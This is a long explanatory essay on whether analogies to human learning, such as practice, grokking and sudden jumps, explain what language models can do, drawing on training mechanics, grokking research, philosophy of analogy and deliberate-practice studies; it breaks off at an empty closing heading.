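# Do analogies to human learning, such as practice and grokking, explain what language models can do?

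## What do people mean when they say a language model practices or groks?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Researchers and journalists often explain what these programs can do in terms of human learning, saying that a model practiced, that it grokked a task, or that its ability took off. Researchers say that a neural network, the kind of program to which language models belong, groks when it begins to succeed on new examples long after it has fitted the examples in its training data. Richard Baraniuk, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Rice University, connected grokking with practice in *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, a news article by Sandrine Ceurstemont in Communications of the ACM. He mentioned the popular rule that a person needs 10,000 hours of practice to become an expert in any field. To him,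 grokking suggested that a network, too, may need more repetition before it truly masters a task. After long enough, he said, perhaps "stable expertise or the ability to apply what it has learned" emerges.

The comparison is a passing remark qualified by "perhaps", so it would be unfair to treat it as a theory. But it is based on an experiment, so we can check how far it holds. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained networks, mostly to classify images, and tested them on adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to see that nevertheless mislead a network. One small network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits for 100,000 steps, with 200 digits per step, so it went through each digit about 20,000 times. Its accuracy on the altered digits began to climb only after roughly 10,000 steps. Across the experiments,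 networks learned to classify adversarial examples long after they could classify ordinary new images. They did gain resistance to small distortions late in training, after heavy repetition, but that is some way from expertise, and the experiments included no human learners.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, uses the same 10,000 hours of practice to make a different point. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that models resemble a student who has practiced one kind of problem for that long and may not be much good at anything else. If long practice can describe both skill that transfers to other tasks and skill that doesn't, we can't predict from the comparison alone whether a model's skill will transfer.

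People often make three claims about language models: that they improve by practice, much as a pianist does; that they grok; and that their capabilities grow nonlinearly, or in jumps, so that an ability seems to be missing and then suddenly appears. The third claim dates back to the first GPT model. According to *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, that model's developers wrote in 2018 that at some point in training it "acquired" the ability to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, and that its performance "jumped". Researchers disagree about whether such jumps come from the model or from the way people score it.

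### How a language model is made

The three claims are about different stages of making a model, and readers who don't know those stages can easily confuse the claims.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Given some text, the model uses its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, to compute the probability that each token on its list comes next. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models whose entire training record the team released. The largest has about 379 billion weights and a list of 250,624 tokens.

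A model's weights are typically random at the start of training, as Trott points out in *How a model got its weights*, and its predictions are worthless. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a training run. Two runs that differ only in seed can produce different results, so researchers repeat a run with several seeds to find out how much of a result is due to chance.

Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of text, lets the model predict each token from the ones before it, and works out the loss, which measures how surprised the model was on average by the tokens that really came next:

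loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens in the batch, and p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token at each position. A token adds about 0.7 to the sum if p was one half, and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. The computer then works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next batch.

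Pretraining, the first and longest stage, repeats this step many times. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, about 10 trillion of them synthetic (generated or rewritten by software). According to the K2 Team, a model gets most of its knowledge and general command of language at this stage. A model in pretraining sees most of its text about once, whereas a pianist plays the same scales every day, so the comparison with 10,000 hours of practice already fits poorly. People have also compared pretraining with childhood and with evolution. When Patel raised both comparisons, Sutskever granted some similarity, but he had just said, "I don't think there is a human analog to pre-training."

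The later stages of training start from the pretrained weights. In fine-tuning, developers use the same procedure to continue training the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, such as demonstrations of how to carry out a request.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes closer to what most people would call practice. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the computer changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simple form that Sutskever described to Patel, the attempt is scored only when it is complete, and that score is the training signal for every action in it. The model therefore learns nothing until the attempt ends, which may take thousands of actions. The K2 Team made five specialist versions of their largest model by running RL separately in five domains, including web search, tool use and scientific reasoning.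 They then merged the weights of all five into a single model, a step with no equivalent in a person's schooling. The merge took a few minutes and kept most of what each specialist had gained.

All of these stages change the weights, but answering a question does not. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Reasoning models, which produce pages of intermediate working before they answer, work the same way. If a user corrects a mistake, the model may well do better for the rest of the conversation, because the correction is now part of the text it works from. The correction doesn't carry over to a new conversation unless the software has stored a note of it and supplies it again, or the developer later trains on the exchange. So a model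 does not get better at a task merely because millions of people ask for it. Someone who says that a model practiced must mean something that happened either in training or within a single conversation.

Developers save checkpoints, copies of a model's weights at particular moments in training, to track how its abilities change. The K2 Team released 380 of them for their six models. Anyone can test an early checkpoint and a late one on the same benchmark, a standard set of tasks with fixed scoring. Without such a series, claims about when an ability appeared are mostly guesswork.

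The tasks also have to be new to the model, because a network can score perfectly on its training examples by memorizing them. Success on examples outside the training data is called generalization. Quanta Magazine (2024) explains that the loss usually falls on both training data and new data until the network begins to overfit, when the training loss keeps falling but the loss on new data rises. Researchers typically stop training at that point. Grokking attracted attention because it happens in runs that continued long after it.

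### Label, hypothesis and explanation

Robert A. Heinlein invented the word "grok" for the Martians in his 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. It literally means to drink, and by extension to understand something so completely that one merges with it. Programmers later adopted it as slang for knowing a language or tool thoroughly. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) gave the name to a pattern in small networks learning tables of arithmetic, which succeeded on held-out entries long after they had succeeded on the training entries.

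When Power and colleagues wrote "We call this phenomenon 'grokking'," they used the word as a label, which identifies a pattern for others to look for without claiming what causes it. They could have called the pattern "late generalization" without changing their findings. "Practice" can also be a label, for training in which a model makes repeated attempts and gets a score for each. So can "jump," for a score that stays near chance at several checkpoints and is high at the next.

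A borrowed word can also suggest a hypothesis. Someone who thinks of RL as practice may guess that, as in people, varied exercises carry over to new problems better than uniform ones. An experiment can then show whether the guess is right. Such words can influence a great deal of work. Sutskever's own example, in the conversation with Patel, is "scaling". Companies knew from that one word to add more data and computing power to the existing recipe.

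Explanation requires more than either. To explain why a model can do something, we have to identify what produced the ability, precisely enough to say what would have happened if that cause had been different. A doctor who tells a patient that she can't sleep because she has insomnia, for example, has named the complaint but not its cause.

Critics of the vocabulary object mainly that people start treating a label as an explanation, usually without saying so. Power and colleagues do this in a small way in the abstract of their 2022 paper, where they write that networks sometimes learn "through a process of 'grokking'" a pattern, as though grokking were a mechanism. In the body of the paper, they use the word for the shape of a curve. The abstract's wording does no harm, because the curves are on the same page. The word matters more in a recent argument about why language models still make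 mistakes that no comparably clever person would make. The pseudonymous writer Gwern starts from a real puzzle, that networks need vastly more data than people seem to, and proposes that developers try to induce grokking in very large models. In *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, Goedecke summarizes the first step of Gwern's argument as the claim that today's models generalize worse than people because they "have not grokked their core domains".

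How much that "because" explains depends on what "grokked" means. In the 2022 paper's sense, the claim is that no late rise in accuracy on new examples has happened, which describes a curve without giving a reason for it. In Heinlein's sense, the claim is that models lack a deep understanding of their subjects, but the evidence for this is that they generalize badly, which is what needs explaining. Goedecke himself takes it to mean that at least one more giant leap in generalization is to come. That forecast may be right, but it cannot explain why models fall short today.

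Goedecke is more careful than this one line suggests. He flags words like "notices" as metaphors when he applies them to a model, and he admits how hard it is to tell grokking from ordinary generalization in a large model's training record. The rest of the argument is also stronger, because it treats grokking as a testable hypothesis, whatever its odds of success. The test is to train an enormous model on a comparatively small dataset and continue for weeks or months after the training loss has reached zero and nothing seems to be happening. If performance on new material then leaps, that would show Gwern was right.

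Another reason to be wary of explaining a model's ability by saying that it grokked is that researchers still don't agree on what causes grokking. In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) review eleven proposed mechanisms and conclude that no single one fully accounts for it. In one, separate sub-networks compete inside the model until the one that generalizes wins. In another, part of the delay comes from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, which stall learning until someone corrects the calculation. Researchers also disagree on whether grokking requires weight decay, a routine technique that keeps weights small during training.

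The meaning of "grokking" can also broaden as more researchers use the term. Humayun and colleagues count late resistance to adversarial examples as a new form of grokking, even in networks that had generalized to ordinary test images at the usual time. They acknowledge the extension and say exactly how they generated the altered images. Still, the "always" in their title covers more than the 2022 definition would allow. A reader who knows only that definition could easily conclude that every network suddenly generalizes long after fitting its training data, which the experiments did not find. One of the networks was a 12-layer language model that learned to predict the next character of Shakespeare, which is far smaller than a model with 379 billion weights.

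Critics ask only that anyone who says a model "practices" or "groks" state what they measured, in what units, and what else could have produced the same result. This criticism doesn't prove that the comparisons are false. A vague word can still describe a real similarity, just as people were right to talk about heat long before anyone could say what it was.

To test whether Baraniuk's remark meets that demand, researchers could train two copies of the same language model checkpoint for the same number of steps on the same kind of problem. One copy would go through a small set of problems repeatedly, while the other would get fresh problems throughout. The researchers would repeat this with several seeds and score both copies on problems that neither had seen. If the copy that repeated problems does better, then repetition has an effect of its own, and someone reasoning from the 10,000 hours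 would have predicted a result that "it had more training data" does not predict. If the other copy does as well or better, the plainer description is enough. Whether analogies to human learning explain what language models can do has to be decided by results like these, and the answer may well differ for practice, grokking and jumps.

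## When does an analogy explain something?

An experiment can test a comparison between people and language models only if we first work out what the comparison implies. Philosophers and psychologists have studied how to do that for analogies in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the basic argument: two systems are alike in some known respects and one has a further feature, so the other plausibly has it too. The system we know better is called the source, and the one we want to learn about is the target. When someone says that a model practices, the source is a person learning a skill and the target is a model in training.

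### Which similarities count

In a 1966 book on models and analogies in science, the philosopher Mary Hesse laid out arguments by analogy as a table with one column for the source, the system we draw the analogy from, and one for the target, the system we apply it to. The features that match make up the positive analogy, and the known differences make up the negative analogy. Both terms come from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The neutral analogy is made up of features that the source has and the target may or may not share.

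A pianist practicing scales and a language model in reinforcement learning both make repeated attempts, get some verdict on them and tend to do better afterwards. These similarities are the positive analogy. The K2 Team merged its specialist models into one, which nobody can do with pianists, so this difference is part of the negative analogy. Whether varied exercises carry over to new problems better than uniform ones starts out in the neutral analogy, which covers possible similarities that haven't been established. An analogy is most useful for these, because they are guesses that someone can test.

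We can't judge an analogy just by counting the matches, because some matches have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein showed this with an example. "Has the same color as," applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as," applied to lines. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that lines of the same length do too.

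Hesse therefore required a causal link, within the source, between the known similarities and the feature we want to infer. That rules out the swan example, but also some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its color, crooked path and noise. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so he predicted that it would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to pointed metal.

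The psychologist Dedre Gentner put the weight on relations. According to her theory of structure mapping, which Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, summarizes, we match things by the part they play in a system of relations, and they need not look alike. A wire looks nothing like a water pipe, for example, but the same equation describes both:

voltage difference = current × resistance

pressure difference = flow rate × a constant for the pipe

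When people draw an analogy, they prefer to carry over whole systems of connected relations, such as causes and their effects, rather than isolated facts. If the source has a part of the system that the target seems to lack, they infer that the target has it too.

Surface likeness strongly affects which analogies come to mind. In an experiment that Gentner reports, participants had to make a persuasive argument about a situation that paralleled the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of them used the film, compared with 30% when it did not. A chatbot's fluent English gives it a strong surface likeness to a person. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists natural language and an emotional tone among the superficial resemblances that lead people to see human capacities in AI systems.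 We should therefore expect comparisons with human learners to come to mind easily, whether or not the underlying relations match.

A close match of relations isn't enough for an analogy to explain something, either. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests by analogy that simple organisms might live on Mars. Mars matches Antarctica better today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so life is less likely on Mars today despite the closer match.

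The philosopher Paul Bartha tried to fix these problems with two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the feature we infer, whether a cause, a proof or a strong correlation. The second, potential for generalization, requires reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it.

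### An analogy that worked and one that misled

Joseph Priestley's 1769 argument about electricity satisfies both of Bartha's conditions. A hollow charged sphere exerts no electrical force on objects inside it. Priestley knew that gravity also vanishes inside a hollow shell of uniform density, so he suggested that electrical force, like gravity, weakens with the square of the distance.

The prior association here is a piece of geometry. From any point inside the shell, draw a narrow double cone that cuts out a small patch of the shell on either side, at distances r₁ and r₂. The mass of each patch is proportional to the square of its distance. If the pull of a given mass falls off as 1/rⁿ, then the two opposite pulls compare as follows:

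pull₁ / pull₂ = (r₁² / r₁ⁿ) / (r₂² / r₂ⁿ) = (r₁ / r₂)²⁻ⁿ

The ratio is 1 at every point only if n = 2, so the pulls cancel everywhere only under an inverse-square law. The proof works for any force that spreads evenly from its source. Unlike gravity, electric forces can repel as well as attract, but pushes cancel in the same way as pulls. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb's measurements in the 1780s supported an inverse-square law for electric force.

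Physicists once thought of heat as a fluid. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones, much as a fluid flows from where there is more of it to where there is less, and this comparison helped them work out how heat spreads through solids. Because the total amount of a fluid stays the same as it moves around, they concluded that the total amount of heat does too. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat and mechanical work can turn into each other. The fluid comparison still works for heat moving along a metal bar, but it leads to the wrong answer about how much heat a drill can produce.

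The philosopher John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that a careful physicist in 1800 could have foreseen that the fluid comparison would fail. Logic textbooks warn against weak analogies, but this one looked strong until new experiments showed otherwise. Norton concludes that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and that scientists do better to treat an analogy as a factual claim and investigate it.

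Norton uses the example of Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The points grew until they joined it, just as mountain peaks on Earth catch the sun before the plains do. He inferred that the Moon had mountains and calculated that the tallest were about four miles high. In Norton's view, the Earth was only a convenient illustration. Galileo could equally have mentioned a face turning toward a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up first. The points of light appear because sunlight travels in straight lines and reaches high ground first, and this explanation doesn't need to mention the Earth.

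This suggests that an analogy can make an idea worth testing, but explains something only when we can name what the two systems share and show that the one being explained has it. If "practice" explains what a language model can do, we should be able to say what the model has in common with the pianist without using the word "practice".

### Taking the human word away

AI researchers have had a test for this since the 1970s. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) complained about "wishful mnemonics," names that describe what programmers hope a piece of a program will do. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) recounts his example of a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND." McDermott advised the researcher to call it "G0034" instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it does some part of understanding. According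 to a summary of the paper by Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, McDermott admitted to making the same mistakes himself.

The essay *Truly Part of You* describes another of McDermott's cases. Some programs stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. The link looks much less impressive if the second label is changed to G1073, and if every label were changed, nobody could tell whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers.

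Not every scientific term would fail this test, which removes only what a name contributes by itself. A physicist could replace "wave" with a random symbol and lose very little, because the equations would still describe how light behaves.

Programmers in 1976 wrote and named the parts of their programs by hand. Nobody names the billions of weights in a language model, so today the wishful names tend to appear in descriptions of its training and test results. If we replace the suggestive words in "the model practiced until it grokked addition" with symbols, we get "the model G101 until it G102 G103." From this we learn only that one thing went on for a while and then another happened, and we need a record of the experiment to learn the rest.

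| Word | What we would assume about a person | What a researcher could report instead |
|---|---|---|
| practiced | She tried hard, noticed her mistakes and corrected them. | How many training steps the model had, on which sums, and whether they were repeated or new |
| until | The work is what got her there. | The order of events, plus a comparison run if the claim is about cause |
| grokked | She suddenly saw how it works. | Accuracy on held-out sums rose long after accuracy on the training sums had |
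| addition | She can add any two numbers, anywhere. | Exactly which sums the researcher tested |

In an invented example, a network trains repeatedly on 5,000 of the 8,100 possible sums of two two-digit numbers. After 2,000 steps, it answers all 5,000 correctly but almost none of the 3,100 it has not seen. By step 40,000, it answers nearly all of the other 3,100 correctly too.

The late improvement on the 3,100 sums would be a real finding, because those sums were never in the training data and a table of memorized answers could not produce it. But it would not be evidence of effort, self-correction or sudden insight, since the researcher measured none of them. We also can't tell whether the network could add three-digit numbers or total a restaurant bill. We don't know that the repetition caused the improvement, because there was no matching run without the repetition.

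### Names that get ahead of the evidence

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) found the same habit in modern research. They call a new technical term a suggestive definition if its everyday meaning suggests claims that nobody has argued for. One of their examples is "reading comprehension". Researchers examined a reading comprehension test built from news articles and found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions. Only 2% needed more than one, and the rest were ambiguous or contained errors.

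Mitchell points out that names like this led to headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading." Models have improved enormously since she wrote, and some of those headlines may well be true now, but the scores at the time were evidence only of how well models did on those particular tests.

The term "generalization" can also mislead. Lipton and Steinhardt class it among what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which pack several meanings together. Strictly, it means success on new examples of the same kind as the training data, as with the 3,100 sums. People also use it for carrying a skill over to a different kind of problem, or from the laboratory to ordinary life. If someone reports that a network generalized in the strict sense and we assume a broader one, we will overestimate what the network can do.

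Technical terms can cause the same problem, so avoiding words from human life would not solve it. For example, batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network during training. The paper that introduced it attributed its success to reducing "internal covariate shift," a change in how those signals are distributed, but did not specify how to measure that change. Other researchers then repeated the explanation as well known, but later work suggests it may be wrong.

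Mitchell argues that describing AI systems in human terms can mislead the public and unconsciously influence how experts think about their own systems, though researchers often defend the terms as harmless shorthand. She supports this mainly with quotations, so her point about experts is plausible but unproven. Some of her examples are also more defensible than she allows. David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, said that late in one match "AlphaGo thought it would win." The program calculates its chance of winning at each move, so his claim can be restated as a probability.

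### The case for loose words

A good argument against asking for definitions too early is that researchers often have to work with a vague idea for years before they know which version of it is worth measuring. McDermott wrote that AI researchers were justifiably proud, in private, of exploring weird ideas, "because pursuing them is the only way to make progress."

For example, Charles Darwin's loose idea of natural selection was much better than his attempt to make it exact. He compared how breeders select animals with what happens in nature, and in a letter of 1860 he claimed only that the comparison made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree." He then looked at how many facts the idea could explain. He did not know how heredity works, and the detailed mechanism he proposed in 1868, in which every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs,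 was wrong.

Something similar could easily happen with language models. If researchers agreed to define practice as repeated training on the same data, it would be easy to measure, but the definition would leave out reinforcement learning on new problems, which is closer to what a pianist does. Once a field has a standard measure, people work to improve their results on it and can take a long time to notice that it measures the wrong thing. Sutskever may have been describing a case of this in the interview with Patel, when he complained that models do better on tests than in practical use.

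Mathematics can also give false confidence. Lipton and Steinhardt mention Adam, a popular method for adjusting a network's weights. The paper that introduced it included a convergence theorem for a simpler class of problems than neural networks pose. Other researchers later found that the proof was incorrect, although Adam worked well.

Refusing to use human concepts also has drawbacks. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers worry so much about anthropomorphism (crediting models with human qualities on too little evidence) that they make the opposite mistake of holding models to human standards without asking whether those standards are fair. In one study, for instance, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training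 and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models matched or outperformed people.

Millière and Rathkopf also argue that a model can have an ability even if it works differently from us. A network with a general method for addition can add, even if no person would do it that way, whereas one with a huge table of memorized sums can't. They think researchers should start with human abilities when deciding what to look for in models, then revise their concepts of those abilities as they learn what happens inside the models.

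That seems right to me as a policy only if the revising really happens, and the history of physics gives some reason to worry.

In the nineteenth century, some physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and spent years searching the light that atoms emit for patterns like those of musical tones. Quantum theory eventually explained this light in an entirely different way. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) traces a similar habit in AI back to Alan Turing's imitation game, a test of whether a machine could converse like a person. The paper recommends examining the assumptions behind such comparisons as well as the words, and offers alternatives that aren't based on people.

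A reasonable compromise is to accept loose words while people are looking for ideas, and to set a higher standard once they use those words to explain a result or decide how to train a model. Lipton and Steinhardt praise the paper that introduced dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The paper speculates at length about a parallel with sexual reproduction, but only in a section labeled "Motivation."

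### Four questions to ask

Someone who offers an analogy with human learning as an explanation should be able to answer four questions.

1. What maps to what? A pianist's day of practice could correspond to one training step, a whole training run or a single conversation. Until we know which, we can't tell what the comparison implies. The relations have to match as well as the parts, so we also need to know what plays the role of feedback and how it changes later attempts.

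2. What does the analogy predict that a rival explanation does not? Priestley's did well here, because a force that weakened with the cube of the distance would not have vanished throughout the sphere. For language models, the usual rival is simply that the model had more training data.

3. What would we do differently if it were true? Franklin's comparison told people to put up a pointed rod and see what happened. Gwern's hypothesis about grokking would have developers keep training on the same small dataset. Someone who thinks that models mainly lack broad experience would spend the same computing power on new data.

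4. Where does it break? Engineers use a rule called the Reynolds analogy, which treats a moving fluid's loss of heat to the walls of a pipe as if it worked like its loss of momentum through friction. In symbols, f/8 = St, where f measures the friction and St the rate of heat transfer. The rule is useful because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. It fails for smoothly flowing fluids and for turbulent liquids, and it is only a rough approximation for turbulent gases. Engineers learned those limits by measuring, so they know when they can use it.

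## What would it mean for a language model to practice?

To compare a model's practice with a person's, we first need to define practice in people. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer, 1993) used the term deliberate practice for activities designed to improve a learner's performance. According to the research it reviewed, people learn best when they concentrate and make an effort, the task suits what they already know, they find out immediately how they did, and they repeat the same or similar tasks. Under good conditions, their performance improves along a regular curve known as the power law of practice.

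Much of what people do in a field falls outside this definition. A batter may get 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour baseball game, but in three hours with a dedicated pitcher he gets several hundred and can work on a particular weakness. Ericsson and colleagues count the session with the pitcher as deliberate practice, but not the game.

Repetition alone isn't enough either. Clerks with years of daily experience still add numbers far more slowly than they can when they do their best. In one study where people practiced remembering long strings of digits, a participant who only rehearsed the digits hardly improved, while those who connected them with things they already knew improved greatly. One college student went from 7 digits to 79 after more than 200 hours of training because he found a better method.

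### What hours of practice explain about people

The 10,000 hours that Baraniuk and Sutskever both mentioned go back to the 1993 study, in which violin students in Berlin estimated how much they had practiced alone since they took up the instrument. By the age of 20, the best had practiced for an average of more than 10,000 hours, the good ones about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600. Malcolm Gladwell turned the top figure into a rule in his 2008 book *Outliers*, but Ericsson never accepted it. Ericsson and Harwell wrote in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (2019) that there was no evidence for a magical number. Ericsson estimated that winning an international piano competition took about 25,000 hours of practice.

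*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara and colleagues, 2014) combined 88 studies covering 11,135 participants. The average correlation between hours of deliberate practice and performance was 0.35. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in people's performance that is associated with variation in their hours, about 12%. This share was 26% for games, 21% for music and 18% for sports, but only 4% for education and less than 1% for professions. It was also higher for predictable activities such as running (24%) than for unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency (4%). The researchers later corrected the overall figure to 14%, according to *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020).

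Ericsson and Harwell objected that the 88 studies included many activities that were not deliberate practice. When they kept only studies that met stricter criteria, the share rose to 29%, or 61% after they adjusted for unreliable measurements. Hambrick and colleagues answered that Ericsson's criteria had shifted, sometimes requiring a teacher to design the practice and sometimes allowing the performer to do it. He had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several of his own and others he had once cited to support his theory.

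Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the violin study with 39 students, and this time the interviewers did not know which group each student was in. Practice still had a substantial effect, but a much smaller one than in 1993, and the groups' practice hours no longer matched their skill levels. Teacher-designed practice explained no more of the difference in skill than practice alone did. Researchers still disagree about what "practice" covers, so the word has no agreed definition to carry over to language models.

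These percentages describe differences between people, not how much practice improves any one person. Everyone might improve enormously with training, yet hours of practice could explain little of the difference between people if some learn much faster than others. In one study of chess players, those who reached master level reported anywhere from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice. With a language model, we usually want to know how much a given kind of training improved that model. Researchers can measure this directly by saving a checkpoint, training a copy of it and comparing the two, which they can't do with a person.

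### Four things people call practice in a model

People use "practice" for at least four things that happen to language models. These differ in what is repeated, what feedback the model gets and whether any change lasts.

| What people call practice | What repeats | What feedback arrives | What changes | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating training data | The same texts | The correct next token, after every prediction | The weights | The change in the weights, until further training alters it |
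| RL | The model's attempts at tasks | A score, usually at the end of each attempt | The weights | The change in the weights, until further training alters it |
| Repeated attempts at answer time | Attempts at one question | None, unless a program or a person checks them | The text, if earlier attempts stay in it | Nothing, unless someone stores it |
| Examples in the prompt | Solved problems of the same kind | None on the model's own attempts | The text the model works from | Nothing after the conversation |

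When a model goes through the same training data again, it predicts text that someone else wrote. This is closer to rereading a book of solved problems than to solving them. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) similarly distinguishes pretraining and fine-tuning, which fit a model to a fixed outside dataset, from RL, in which the model learns from its own output. A student can learn both by rereading solutions and by solving problems, but we would normally call only the second practice.

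Rereading helps a model up to a point. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), found that training on the same text up to about four times lowered the loss almost as much as training on an equal amount of new text. Further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all. This result for ordinary pretraining is nearly the opposite of the lesson Baraniuk drew from 10,000 hours. It doesn't refute Gwern's proposal, though, which concerns training that continues far past the usual stopping point.

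Answering a question doesn't change a model's weights, so repeated attempts have no lasting effect on the model, though they resemble practice. If a model tries a hard question 100 separate times and a program picks out an answer that works, the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. If the earlier attempts and their error messages stay in the conversation, later attempts can be better, much as when a person revises her work, but the improvement lasts only for that conversation.

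Examples in the prompt can make a large difference, as they did in the test of nested clauses that Millière and Rathkopf describe. But the model hasn't attempted anything when it reads them. It is like a student who gets a page of worked examples just before an exam and has to hand the page back afterwards.

That leaves RL, which has the best claim to the word, because the model makes its own attempts and the effect lasts.

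### One update with eight attempts

Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5. The correct answer is 1. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because the software picks tokens partly at random. Two of the eight end with the correct answer. A program gives each solution a reward r of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

Oakland University's *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a lecture on training reasoning models, gives a common formula for turning these rewards into a training signal:

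A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. With two successes in eight, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. Each correct solution gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. The computer then changes the weights to make every token in the two correct solutions somewhat more probable in its place, and every token in the six wrong ones somewhat less probable. Each correct solution gets a push three times as strong as each wrong one does, because successes are rarer here.

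After this one step, the model might solve the problem 26% of the time instead of 25%. Training repeats the step with thousands of other problems, and the small changes add up.

If all eight solutions fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model can therefore learn only from problems that it solves some of the time. This is similar to human practice, for which Ericsson and colleagues also require tasks that suit what the learner already knows. But the arithmetic is enough to derive this limit without the analogy to practice.

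The comparison works less well for locating mistakes. A violinist can usually hear which note was off, but this training rewards or penalizes every token in a solution equally. If a correct solution contains a wrong turn that the model later recovered from, the wrong turn becomes more probable too. If a wrong solution has nine good lines and a slip in the tenth, all ten lines become less probable.

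The model also makes each of the eight attempts without seeing the others. Ericsson and Harwell's criteria for deliberate practice include repeated attempts, with the learner revising each one in light of the last until she gets close to the goal. A standard RL update has no such sequence. The model can revise its work within a single long solution or a conversation, but only the weight update makes any change last, whereas a person who practices revises her work and retains what she learns at the same time.

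Sutskever told Patel that RL could learn faster with a value function, which estimates partway through an attempt how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows she made a mistake without waiting for the game to end. Sutskever thinks something similar explains how a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, because the teenager can already sense when the drive is going badly. On this account, people get feedback sooner than models do, and developers could try to remove that difference.

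### The student who has "it"

Sutskever compares two students. The first decides to become the best competitive programmer, practices for 10,000 hours, memorizes the techniques and gets to the top. The second finds competitive programming interesting, practices for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever asked Patel which student will have the better career, and Patel chose the second. Sutskever agreed, and said that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competitive programming problem ever written and then generate more.

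One testable prediction of this analogy is that a model's improvement from heavy training on a narrow set of problems should carry over poorly to other work.

Patel then asked what the student with 100 hours had been doing beforehand. For a model, that means pretraining, so the analogy can't explain anything about models without an answer to this question. Sutskever replied that such students have the "it" factor, and that he had known one as an undergraduate. His remark that pretraining has no human analog came shortly afterwards. "It" names the fact that some people learn a great deal from little practice, without explaining it. He was frank about this, and later in the interview he said that he had opinions about the underlying principle but could not discuss them.

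The example is also less informative about practice than it seems. Sutskever picked a student who did really well after only 100 hours, which very few people do. Such a student has already shown that she learns fast, so we would expect her to have a good career whatever we believed about narrow practice. We can't tell from the example whether practicing for another 9,900 hours would hurt her career.

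Patel's question has a partial answer for models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments with models that learned chess in the same stages as a language model: pretraining on human games, then fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, then RL. The lower a model's loss after pretraining, the better it played after RL. Models with more pretraining also gained more from each increase in computing power for RL. Each doubling of the number of pretraining tokens increased this gain by about the same amount. A language model with a billion weights showed a similar pattern in mathematics, at checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining.

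A model that picks up a skill quickly in RL may therefore do so because of what it learned earlier. The finding replaces Sutskever's "it" with something measurable. It doesn't explain why a person can learn so much from far less text than any of these models had, which was the puzzle behind his remark.

He offered another reason why models might do better on tests than in practical use. Developers want good test results when they release a model, so they may design RL tasks that resemble the tests, perhaps without meaning to. This explanation doesn't require models to be poor learners, since an ordinary student whose teacher had seen the exam would show the same gap.

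### Does RL add abilities or make them reliable?

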